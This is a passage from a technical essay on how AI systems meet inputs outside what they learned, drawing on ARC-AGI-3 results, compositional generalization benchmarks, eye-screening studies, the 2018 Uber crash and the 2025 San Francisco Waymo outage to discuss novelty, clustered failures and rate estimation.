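The gap was larger for GPT-6 Astra, released by September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. With the reasoning setting turned off, the model scored 96.7% on the adapted setup and 35.2% on the standard one. Access to earlier work therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount of reasoning at each step.

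A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, but only with the adapted setup, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

GPT-6 Astra kept notes on the games' rules, the positions of objects and its plans in a compact, code-like notation. In a separate setup that allowed it to run code, it wrote a solver for a maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. This is close to Silva's test of whether a program has captured a sequence's structure.

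Rocha and colleagues argue that language models learn "what logic looks like" instead of its rules, citing older tests with altered maths problems and puzzles. That claim is too broad for a model that can work out unfamiliar games. Their narrower argument, that correct extrapolation requires an exact version of the rule, fits the solvers GPT-6 Astra wrote. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so results from them are weaker evidence about settings where the rules are vague or change.

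### When to call an input off-model

A low ARC-AGI-3 score in one setup is weak evidence that a game's rules lie outside a model's hypothesis class. The scores measure actions, not probabilities, and a low score can come from poor exploration or lost notes. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 98.6% with the adapted one, using the same trained network.

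An input can be off-model for a network in a single pass but not when the same network can reason before answering or run code. The clearest example is parity, where a transformer may do no better than chance on strings of 10,000 symbols, while a one-line program that counts the 1s gets every answer right. The single-pass result matters if a product passes the string straight to the network, but the input may cause no trouble if the model has an interpreter and uses it.

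The tester can also compute excess bits for the larger system. The tester lets the system reason about the symbols so far, records its probabilities for the next symbol, reveals that symbol, and repeats. The product of the probabilities it gave to the symbols that occurred is the system's p(x), which the tester compares with the alternative code as before. This takes far more computing time than a single pass, and the result depends on the time limit and tools allowed.

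A transformer can be accurate on parity up to its training length and no better than chance beyond it, so the claim that its model rules out parity holds only for a stated range of lengths. Even a system that could find the rule may not search for it in ordinary use, where nobody has said that the input follows one.

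## New combinations of familiar parts

An input can be new to a learner even though every part of it is familiar. An object with ten attributes, each with twenty possible values, can take 20¹⁰ forms, or about 10 trillion. A training set of a billion different objects would contain only one in 10,000 of the possible forms. But it would contain each value of each attribute about 50 million times, so the learner would have plenty of data about the parts.

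### Storing combinations and multiplying parts

*Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes such tasks with one function for each part of the input and another that joins the results. A learner that finds these functions needs only 200 table rows for the ten attributes, one for each value, while a learner that stores whole combinations needs 10 trillion. A billion training examples fill in very few of those 10 trillion rows.

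A learner that stores combinations assigns almost no probability to new ones. Suppose almost every input in use is new, but the learner assigns only one millionth of its probability to everything it has not seen. An alternative code could assign nearly all its probability to new combinations, divided among them in the same proportions. Each new combination would then have about a million times as much probability as the learner assigns it, so the learner's code would use about 20 excess bits for each new input.

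Xu and colleagues found that a language model can switch between the two approaches. They showed each model all sixteen four-letter strings, with two options for each letter, and the 4 × 4 grid that each string produced. Each letter controlled four cells of the grid. They then asked each model for a program to reproduce the grids. A program that handles the letters separately needs a table of 40 values, while one that lists all sixteen cases needs 320.

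OpenAI's o3-mini wrote programs with an average of 47 values when each letter controlled one row, and 318, almost the full list, when each letter controlled four random cells. The rule for the random cells was still short, since about 26 bits can specify which letter controls which cells, but o3-mini stored the values instead. GPT-4o wrote much shorter programs for the random grids, but they got nearly every grid wrong. Both models are now old, and a program is only indirect evidence about the probabilities a model would give.

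The opposite mistake is to rely on the parts too much. A learner that treats the parts as independent multiplies their probabilities, so it gives almost nothing to parts that regularly occur together. Take three unusual properties, each of which appears in 2 of 10,000 inputs. If they are independent, the probability that an input has all three is

(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹²,

or 8 in a trillion. But a single fault in a file might leave it with no title, no author and an impossible date. If the three properties always coincide, the probability is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. An input with all three then has 24.6 excess bits. A service that receives a billion inputs a day would expect one such input every four months if the properties were independent, and 200,000 a day if they always coincided.

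A sample of 10,000 inputs may not show which is closer to the truth. If a tenth of the inputs with one of the properties also have the other two, the probability of all three is 2 in 100,000. That is 2.5 million times the figure under independence, but a sample of 10,000 would still contain no such input about 82% of the time. The same problem affects methods that estimate the chance of a rare AI failure by multiplying the chances of its separate conditions.

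A learner can avoid the simplest version of this error by also recording how often each pair of values occurs together. For the ten attributes, that takes 18,000 entries, still far fewer than 10 trillion. But some rules about which parts go together do not show up in any pair, and parity is again an example. Suppose an input has three yes-or-no attributes and the number of yeses is always even. Every pair of attributes then looks like two independent coin tosses, so a model of pairs needs 3 bits for each input, while a code that uses the rule needs 2.

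### How much ordinary text is new

Researchers can measure novelty in text by counting the sequences of words or tokens absent from the training data. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (*How much do language models copy from their training data?*, 2021) did this for Wikipedia articles kept out of training. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, 2024) compared the Pile, a large training set, with Reddit posts and scientific papers written after its collection. They chose newer text because a quarter of the 1,000-token documents in the Pile's own test set shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, a sign of duplicates.

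In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) searched 1.3 trillion training tokens for the wording of questions from three standard sets. The most recent count, in Kocur's *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (2026), covers Polish text printed before 1918.

| Text | Size of training data | Length of sequence | Share that is new | Source |
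|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 103 million words | 2 words | 6% | McCoy and colleagues |
| Wikipedia articles | 103 million words | 3 words | 31% | McCoy and colleagues |
| Reddit and scientific papers | 334 billion tokens | 2 tokens | 5% | Merrill and colleagues |
| Reddit and scientific papers | 334 billion tokens | 10 tokens | 98% | Merrill and colleagues |
| NQ-Open questions | 1.3 trillion tokens | 3 tokens | 5% | Zhang and colleagues |
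| NQ-Open questions | 1.3 trillion tokens | 5 tokens | 44% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Old Polish texts | 6.7 billion tokens | 13 tokens | 89% | Kocur |
| Old Polish texts | 6.7 billion tokens | 50 tokens | 99% | Kocur |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the texts and the ways of dividing them into tokens differ. Kocur also removed test documents that overlapped heavily with the training data, which raises the share of new sequences. Even so, almost any passage of ordinary length contains sequences absent from the model's training data. The new sequences are often mundane. For example, "sings oh what a" did not occur anywhere in the 1.3 trillion tokens.

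Language models handle most new wording well, whereas they would fail on nearly every sentence if they only stored sequences. McCoy and colleagues examined the new words and sentences that GPT-2 produced and found that the grammar was usually correct, although the meaning fairly often had problems, such as self-contradiction. GPT-2 also formed new words by regular rules, including "IKEA-ness". In another model, Transformer-XL, 74% of the generated sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had.

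New wording in a question is also a weak sign that the answer will be wrong. Zhang and colleagues scored questions by how often their word sequences occurred in training. When they compared a general-knowledge question the model answered correctly with one it got wrong, the correctly answered question had the higher score about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the answer was in a passage supplied with the question, the score predicted correct answers no better than guessing.

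Novelty does make prediction somewhat harder. Merrill and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia-12B, a model trained on the Pile, on the last token of a sequence. For sequences of more than ten tokens, the loss was roughly half as large when the whole sequence had occurred in training as when only the part before the last token had. A perfect model would show some of this difference too, because a continuation that never followed a phrase in 334 billion tokens is usually unlikely. We would have to compare the model with an alternative code to learn how many of the extra bits it could have saved.

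Storage also seems to be a poor use of a network's parameters. Kocur added tables for pairs and triples of tokens to Transformers of several sizes. A model of 16 million parameters, roughly doubled in size by its tables, predicted only as well as a plain model with 1.34 times its original parameters. The benefit was smaller in larger models, and at 349 million parameters the figure was 1.16. These results come from a single collection of text.

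### SCAN, COGS and CFQ

Most new sentences in everyday use resemble many old ones, so they are only mildly novel. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers built harder tests in which the training data contain every part and every rule, but not the combinations in the test. In the best known, SCAN, by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, a model translates commands into actions, so "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. In COGS, the model turns English sentences into logical formulas, and in CFQ it turns questions into database queries. CFQ's training and test sets are chosen to share their parts but differ as much as possible in how they combine them.

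Neural networks of that period often did well on familiar combinations and badly on new ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) ran these tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce a correct answer token by token, with reinforcement learning, which has the model generate several complete answers (here eight per question) and rewards the correct ones. Reinforcement learning started from a model that had already had some supervised training.

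| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, reinforcement | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, new uses of "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4% | 52.5% | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 43.2% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 32.1% |
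| CFQ, average | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

GeoQuery consists of questions about geography. Reinforcement learning helped in every case, but usually by only one to five percentage points. Scores were lowest on the tests with longer answers, which involve length generalization as well as new combinations. A finer reward, which gave credit for the right parts and the right overall pattern, raised Llama's score on longer SCAN commands to 23.4% but otherwise made little difference.

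Fu and Liu also took the three-token fragments in wrong answers on CFQ and GeoQuery, excluding those found in the correct answer, and counted how often they occurred in the training answers. The supervised models' mistakes contained more of the common fragments. This is a mild form of the storage error, since the model produces a familiar sequence when the input requires a new one.

High scores on these tests have become harder to interpret. The test combinations are new to a model trained only on the matching training set, but Xu and colleagues point out that a language model's earlier training on web text may have included them. A score of 80% could therefore overstate how well such a model combines parts. Low scores are less affected, since any earlier exposure evidently did not help enough.

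### Web pages with three to eight components

Newer tests use tasks closer to what people ask of AI agents. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends CompWoB, a test in which a model operates web pages built from a set of ten basic components, into a larger test called CompWoB+. Few of the original tasks had more than five components. CompWoB+ has 100 tasks for each size from three to eight components and keeps the original scoring rules.

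Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 85% with three components to 19% with eight, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 97% to 46%. Both models are small and were not among the strongest when Li and colleagues published the results in August 2026, so the success rates themselves are weak evidence about leading systems. The size of the drops is more informative, because every component was of a familiar kind.

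Li and colleagues then had the same models divide each page into smaller pieces. The model chose a small goal, picked out the relevant part of the page and tried an action in a simulated copy. If a script confirmed that the action worked, the model kept it as an example for the full task. With eight components, this raised success to 61% for Qwen3-8B and 88% for GPT-4o-mini.

The method helped less on more realistic websites. Qwen3-8B completed 12.1% of the WebArena tasks, which involve working copies of shops, maps and other sites. After reinforcement learning on divided pages, it completed 21.0%, compared with 14.8% after training on whole pages with the true results as the reward. In many of the remaining failures, the model chose the wrong action, such as looking for something to click when it had been asked to extract some text and had already found it.

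### Missing rules or accumulating errors

A model's accuracy can fall steeply as tasks gain more parts, even if the model has every rule it needs. If a task has k parts and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability pᵏ. When p is 95%, it completes 86% of tasks with three parts but only 66% of those with eight.

This explanation alone cannot account for how steeply performance falls on CompWoB+. Qwen3-8B's 85% with three components corresponds to 94.7% for each component, and GPT-4o-mini's 97% corresponds to 99.0%.

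| Model | Three components | Eight, predicted from a constant error rate | Eight, actual | Eight, with the page divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 65% | 19% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 92% | 46% | 88% |

To produce the actual results, success on each component must have dropped to about 81% for Qwen3-8B and 91% for GPT-4o-mini. With 100 tasks of each size, chance could shift a result by up to about ten percentage points, much less than these gaps. The calculation assumes that the components in the larger tasks were no harder than those in the smaller ones.

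Dividing the page brought both models close to the prediction. They evidently had the rules for the components, since a model that lacked a rule would have gained much less from a smaller page. The crowded page probably made them apply those rules less reliably. But the method also let the models retry failed actions and check the results, which may explain some of the gain.

The results for longer SCAN commands look at first like an accumulation of separate mistakes. When Llama trained with the finer reward, its answers matched the correct pattern at 92% of positions, but only 23% were entirely correct. The correct answers are at least 24 actions long, and independent mistakes at 8% of positions would leave about 14% of 25-action answers entirely correct, not far from the observed 23%.

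But independent mistakes should vary from one attempt to the next, and Fu and Liu also let the models try each command ten times:

| Training of Llama | Right on one try | Right at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 11.0% | 23.8% |
| Reinforcement, right-or-wrong reward | 18.6% | 23.8% |
| Reinforcement, finer reward | 23.9% | 24.4% |

The model with the finer reward answered 23.9% of commands correctly on one try and 24.4% at least once in ten tries. If it had the same chance of success on every command, the second figure would be 93%, so it must be right almost every time on about a quarter of the commands and wrong almost every time on the rest. Nine more tries produced a right answer for fewer than 1% of the commands it first got wrong, so the average probability of the right answer on those commands was under one in a thousand. That is more than 10 bits of surprisal,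 compared with almost none for a program with SCAN's rules. The true probabilities may be somewhat higher, because Fu and Liu sampled answers with a setting that favours likely ones.

Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have moved correct answers that the supervised model could already produce to the top of its ranking. It hardly changed which commands the model could answer. That lack of change is better evidence of a missing rule than the low score is, although the missing rule may concern length more than combination.

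The two explanations also imply very different numbers of excess bits. A model that has the rules and gets each part right 95% of the time loses only 0.07 bits per part, so it would need about 270 parts to reach 20 excess bits. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 19% of tasks with eight components, which is a loss of 2.4 bits per task if every task was equally hard for it. If it was instead certain to succeed on 19% of the tasks and had almost no chance on the rest, most of the tasks would be far off-model. Repeated attempts at each task could distinguish these cases, since Li and colleagues' success rates are consistent with both.

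### Training on parts or on combinations

If a model had all the rules and only made occasional slips, practice on the separate parts should improve its performance on the combined task. He, Li and colleagues tested this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), using operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list or a search tree. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on single operations and another on sequences of operations, for the same number of steps. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30.

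Training on single operations made the model better at them but barely helped with sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The gap grew when the sequences mixed insertions with deletions. Accuracy after single-operation training stayed close to the untrained model's as the number of switches between insertions and deletions increased, which suggests the model had not learned to apply one kind of operation to the result of the other.

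The largest gap appeared in tasks that split into branches and later join the results. All versions of the model did almost perfectly on single steps, but the version trained only on those steps soon fell to nearly zero success on whole tasks as the problems grew. Small slips are unlikely to explain this, because a model that was right on 98% of steps would still complete 55% of thirty-step tasks. The model trained on single steps apparently lacked a reliable way to find and join results from different branches, a rule that does not appear in any single step. Even the model trained on whole tasks did much worse as they got longer.

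He and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation that combines both causes: errors accumulate, and earlier steps lead the model into intermediate states that practice on single steps did not cover. Each step of a long task can then be less reliable than the same operation in isolation, as with the components on a crowded web page. They also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on worked solutions. The supervised model did well at the training lengths but much worse on longer problems, while the performance of the model trained with reinforcement learning declined less.

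Training data may contain too few combinations. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, report that combinations of skills in training data follow a power law, with a few very common combinations and many rare ones. To add examples of the rare ones, they labelled instructions with the skills each one needs, grouped skills that often occur together, and had a language model write new tasks for less common combinations.

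Wei and colleagues varied the number of skills in each task from two to six, with 500 examples for each number alongside 4,000 single-skill examples. On WildBench, a test of complex instructions, the score rose from −22.75 with single skills alone to 23.91 with pairs added. GPT-4o scores 59.3 on the same test. Larger combinations generally helped further. The amount of data mattered less than its content. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 34.2, fell to 5.0 after training on 52,000 general instructions, and rose to 36.3 after training on 4,000 of the new combined tasks. The two datasets may also differ in quality, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of combining skills. Wei and colleagues also did not vary model size systematically, so their results do not show how far larger models close the gap without special data.

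### Harnesses that divide the task

Developers can also change what the model sees at each step. An agent's harness is the software around the model that supplies its input, runs its tools and passes on the results. Many harnesses put the whole history of a task into every request, so a long task produces inputs unlike any in training. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies an alternative, the Recursive Language Model, which keeps the long material in a separate store. The main model writes code that sends short pieces of this material to fresh calls of a language model. Each call can then receive a familiar kind of request even if the task as a whole is new.

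Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on short tasks and tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the largest jump, the training texts had at most 64,000 tokens and the test texts up to 4 million. When the model trained without a harness, it learned the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. With the recursive harness, its results on long tasks closely followed its results on short ones. Some of what it learned also transferred to other subjects. For instance, practice at finding texts with a similar style helped it find similar mathematics problems.

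The best harness depended on the task. When a short program could solve the problem, as with following links in a graph, a harness that only let the model write code also generalized well. When each piece of text needed a judgement, the model had to delegate the pieces to further calls. In a separate experiment on eight difficult benchmarks, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained a 27-billion-parameter model on easier, artificial versions of the requests it would receive inside the harness. Its results improved by 26.9% on average, and it used about half as many tokens.

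These gains suggest that many failures on new combinations come from how a system presents the task, because the same network does well on smaller pieces. But dividing the task can also bring back the independence error. If each call covers only one part of a file, the model can judge every part normal and miss that three rare properties occur together. The code that joins the answers can detect this only if the model records those properties and compares them.

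## How often deployment produces such inputs

Field studies and accident reports count wrong answers, unusable images and stalled cars, but seldom measure excess bits. They therefore provide only indirect evidence of the deployment rate, which is the share of inputs in use that are off-model. They provide better evidence of how much that rate varies between sites and how often unusual inputs arrive together.

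### Rates per input, per hour and per deployment

Suppose a service receives a billion inputs a day and one in ten million is off-model. The service would receive 100 off-model inputs a day, or about four an hour. A customer who sends 1,000 inputs a day would send one about every 27 years. The rate per input is the same in both cases, so judging how often off-model inputs occur also requires knowing the volume of use.

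The best unit depends on the harm. A rate per input suits a translation service, where each mistake is small and separate. A rate per hour is more useful for a fleet of cars, because staff have to deal with problems as they come up. If a single failure would be disastrous, the important figure is the chance of at least one case during the whole deployment, which is

1 − (1 − r)^N

for a rate r and N independent inputs. At a rate of one in ten million, a deployment that handles ten million inputs has a 63% chance of at least one case.

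Tests without a failure can rule out only fairly high rates. After N such tests, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/N, so 10,000 tests show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. A service with a billion inputs a day could still receive 300,000 such cases a day. If the true rate is one in ten million, 10,000 tests have only a 0.1% chance of including even one case. Lowering the upper limit to one in ten million would take 30 million tests without a failure.

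All this assumes that testers draw inputs at random from real use and that cases are independent. Benchmarks usually violate the first assumption, and a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 violated the second.

### Benchmarks of distribution shift

Researchers benchmark distribution shift by training a model on data from one setting and testing it on data from another. WILDS, a 2021 collection of such benchmarks, includes a task in which a model identifies land and building use in satellite photographs from other places and times. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) investigated why a popular training method designed for such shifts does no better on this task than ordinary training.

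Cai and colleagues' main example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. After training on data from West Virginia, it was right for 70% of people there but only 61% of people in Maryland. They divide a drop in accuracy like this into three parts. The first comes from a larger share of cases that were already hard in training, the second from changes in how the same characteristics relate to employment, and the third from people whose characteristics were rare or absent in the training data.

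To separate these parts, they compare the model's errors on the training data and on the new data, weighting both to match a shared population. If a kind of case makes up a share p of the training data and q of the new data, its weight in the shared population is proportional to pq/(p + q), so a kind missing from either dataset has no weight.

Suppose 80% of training cases are easy and 20% are hard, with error rates of 10% and 40%. In use, 50% are easy, 30% are hard, and 20% are of a new kind with an error rate of 60%. The overall error rises from 16% to 29%. The shared population is about 72% easy and 28% hard, which gives an error of 18.4%. The method therefore attributes 2.4 points of the 13-point rise to a harder mix of familiar cases and 10.6 to cases that were rare or absent in training.

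The new cases could include off-model inputs, but also inputs that the model would handle well after some extra training. Off-model inputs can also occur without a drop in accuracy. If alternating strings were equally common in training and in use, the coin learner would do equally badly on both.

Benchmarks also don't measure how often a shift occurs, because researchers choose the two settings. The nine-point drop applies only to predictions in Maryland, so a firm's overall loss depends on where it does business. A firm that makes 2% of its predictions in Maryland would lose 0.18 points overall, and a firm that makes half of them there would lose 4.5.

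The same shift can also affect two models very differently. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) trained models on 2024 census data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then tested them on data from Texas. They varied the number of input columns the models used.

| Columns used | Accuracy in California | Accuracy in Texas |
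|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| About 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| About 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| About 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The move to Texas lowered the second model's accuracy by 0.7 points and the last model's by 10.3, although the two were almost equally accurate on new data from California. The test also left out many unusual inputs, because Aaronson and colleagues included only people in California's 30 most common occupations, out of 530, to keep the number of columns manageable.

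Results from medicine are similarly mixed. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* notes that medical AI often performs worse outside the sites that supplied its data. But Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease did about as well in a clinical setting in India as it had in earlier studies. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* reports that it detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of patients without severe disease.

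### Eye photographs that a system cannot use

Eye screening is one of the few uses of AI with published figures on what share of inputs are unsuitable. Clinics photograph the back of the eye to look for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Some photographs are too blurred or cloudy to read.

*Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) compares Google's system with human graders on 29,943 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The system rejected 11.2% of them as unusable for judging retinopathy, and the graders rejected 9.5%. The system rejected 15.3% of the same photographs for a related condition, swelling at the centre of the retina, so the share of unusable inputs depends on the condition being judged as well as the photograph.

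These shares don't measure how often off-model inputs occur in deployment. If blur has destroyed the details in a photograph, no other model could do better, so the photograph is more like random noise than an off-model input. A better comparison is with specialists who can read photographs that the system can't.

Specialists re-examined 982 of the Thai photographs on which the system and the graders disagreed. Only the system had rejected 603 of these, and the specialists found 56 of them readable. Only the graders had rejected the other 379, and the specialists found 224 of them unreadable. If these photographs are typical of all the disagreements, the system wrongly rejected about 0.5% of the full set and wrongly accepted about 2.4%.

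Wrong acceptance is probably the more serious error, because the clinic gets a diagnosis with no warning that the photograph was unsuitable. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a study in India, human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes unreadable, but the AI flagged only four of them. Twenty-one of the 50 had cataracts, which cloud the lens, and the AI flagged none of those.

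The shares vary widely between sites. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of AI screening in clinics, found that between 3% and 24% of images were unusable. In another study it covers, the AI rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist rejected 16%, so at least 20% of all images were rejected by the AI but readable to the ophthalmologist. That is about 40 times the 0.5% in Thailand, although the Thai figure is stricter because specialists checked the disputed photographs.

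Some of this variation comes from how clinics take the photographs. *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology* lists programmes that reduced the share of unusable images by giving staff immediate feedback or widening patients' pupils. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in eleven Thai clinics and found that local conditions affected the performance of Google's system. A rate measured at one clinic may therefore poorly predict the rate at another, even with the same software.

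An input can also have the wrong form for a system. The screening product IDx-DR requires two images of each eye, a format that cannot accommodate patients with only one eye, even though having one eye is a simple, regular condition. More training data would not help with this, but a more flexible format would. The competing product RetCAD accepts one to eight images. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* found that missing images prevented IDx-DR from analysing 7.8% of patients and RetCAD from analysing 5.7%.

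### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly.

The software predicted each object's movement from its recent positions and from a goal typical of its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would continue along the lane. When the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. During the woman's crossing, the classification switched several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". After most changes, the software had no history for her and predicted that she would stay where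 she was. When a classification lasted long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the car.

She was walking across the road, and a simple tracker could have predicted her path from her earlier positions. The software's built-in goals for pedestrians did not include crossing away from a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian and could measure their speed. Her movement was therefore close to an off-model input, because it was very regular but was not among the paths the software considered for her.

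After the crash, Uber added the missing goal and made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed. When Uber simulated the crash with these and other improvements, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the point of impact and braked in time.

The human operators of Uber's cars told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and Uber trained them for this. The cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. The NTSB does not give a rate, but if one trip in 100 included such a crossing, there would have been about 500.

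Yet none of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode involved a car hitting a pedestrian. A death required further failures. In the fatal crash, the operator was watching a video on a phone, Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, and Uber's own software held back hard braking for one second after it recognised the danger. Fifty thousand trips without a death put the 95% upper limit at 6 deaths per 100,000 trips, but that figure does not measure how often the software met crossings it could not predict. Crash counts can therefore greatly understate the number of off-model inputs.

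### Traffic signals that failed together

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) describes videos of driverless Waymo taxis that stopped at dark traffic lights, some in the middle of the junction.

Waymo had prepared for dark traffic signals. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The company had used this procedure successfully in smaller power cuts. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation rose so sharply that staff fell behind.

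In a later filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) gave figures for the eleven hours from noon. During that time, 829 of its vehicles spent at least some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted under the regulator's definition, which covers vehicles that cannot proceed without outside help. This allows several different rates:

| Unit | Long stops |
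|---|---|
| Per hour, whole fleet | 145 |
| Per vehicle | 1.9 |
| Per vehicle, per hour in the area | At least 0.17 |
| Per 100 dark signals crossed | At most 23 |

The third figure is a minimum because many vehicles spent less than eleven hours in the area. The last figure is a maximum because some stops had other causes, such as congestion or the behaviour of other drivers. After more than 96% of the stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. San Francisco's transport authority, the SFCTA, counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a vehicle, and reports that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

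Accounts differ on when the trouble began. Waymo reports no notable problems in the first hours and says requests surged at about 5 PM, an hour before it suspended the service. But the head of the city's emergency department told a hearing in March 2026 that problems had started almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Her staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

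Each car had a rule for dark signals and usually applied it, so a dark signal was hardly off-model for an individual car. Waymo seems to have planned how it would confirm crossings on the assumption that such signals would be few or spread out. It had about 70 remote assistants in all. A queue grows whenever requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, even if the average for the year is low. If 60 requests arrive each minute and staff can answer 50, 600 cars are waiting after an hour.

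Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut took down mobile phone networks at the same time as traffic signals. Some of Waymo's facilities also lost power, so the company had begun recalling cars by about 3 PM. Stopped cars then got in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of technology and law, points out that staff may have to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if the system treats each vehicle as independent.

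The error is the same as with the ten sensors that all return the same idle value, but larger. If each of a city's 100 signals is dark for one hour in 10,000, a model that treats them as independent needs about 1,329 bits to encode an hour in which all are dark. A code that reserves a probability of one in 100,000 for a general power cut needs about 17 bits, although it would not shorten the encoding of an hour in which only one signal is dark.

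Waymo responded by adding something like the missing hypothesis. Its staff can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests for confirmation. It also has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

### Estimating a rate when inputs arrive in clusters

Tests are less informative when off-model inputs share a cause. Suppose one day in 1,000 has a power cut and 10% of that day's inputs are off-model, while other days have none. On average, one input in 10,000 is then off-model. If these inputs were spread evenly, 30,000 random inputs would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But if testers collect all 30,000 on a single day, the chance is only 0.1%, and collecting more that day would not raise it.

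The testers need more days because the independent unit is now a day. To show with 95% confidence that power cuts occur on fewer than one day in 1,000, they need 3,000 days without one, which is more than eight years. Testing in many cities at once would help only to the extent that the cities do not share a cause, such as a software update that goes to every car on the same day.

The average rate also doesn't show how bad the worst day is. A service with these power cuts that receives a billion inputs a day would typically go years without a case and then receive 100 million in a day. Staff who plan for the average of 100,000 a day would be idle almost all the time and overwhelmed during a power cut.

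The San Francisco power cut by itself is weak evidence about how often such events occur. If one event happens in some period, the 95% interval for the expected number in a similar period runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, a roughly 200-fold range.

### How data cleaning widens the gap

Developers often remove difficult or odd data before they train or test a model, but users may still supply inputs of the same kind. In *Performance of a deep learning system for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (2022), researchers collected 7,454 eye photographs from a hospital screening programme and removed the 3.5% that were unreadable, which left 7,195.

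Studies commonly exclude unreadable images from their results. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites an earlier review in which about 31 studies had done so. Excluding these images makes a system look better than it will be for patients. If a system gives the right answer for 95% of readable photographs, but 3.5% of all photographs are unreadable, it gives the right answer for only 91.7% of all photographs.

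Language model developers filter web text for repetition, usually by removing pages that repeat the same lines or phrases many times. Many of these pages are menus, spam or automatically generated lists, so the filters generally improve the training data. But server logs, sensor readings and tables are repetitive too, and people paste them into prompts.

The gap a filter creates between training and use depends on which pages it removes as well as how many. Suppose 5% of web pages are highly repetitive and a filter removes 99% of those. Repetitive pages then make up about 0.05% of what is left. If 5% of inputs in use are repetitive, they are about 95 times as common in use as in training. Removing 5% of all pages at random would discard about the same amount of text but leave repetitive pages as common in training as in use.

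Such a gap may matter little for plain repetition. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues found that even untrained GPT-2 networks favour strings with short repeating blocks, so a model probably needs few examples to predict them. A filter is riskier if it removes regularities that the network does not already favour, because the model then lacks the data that could have corrected its bias.

### A ratio for what training left out

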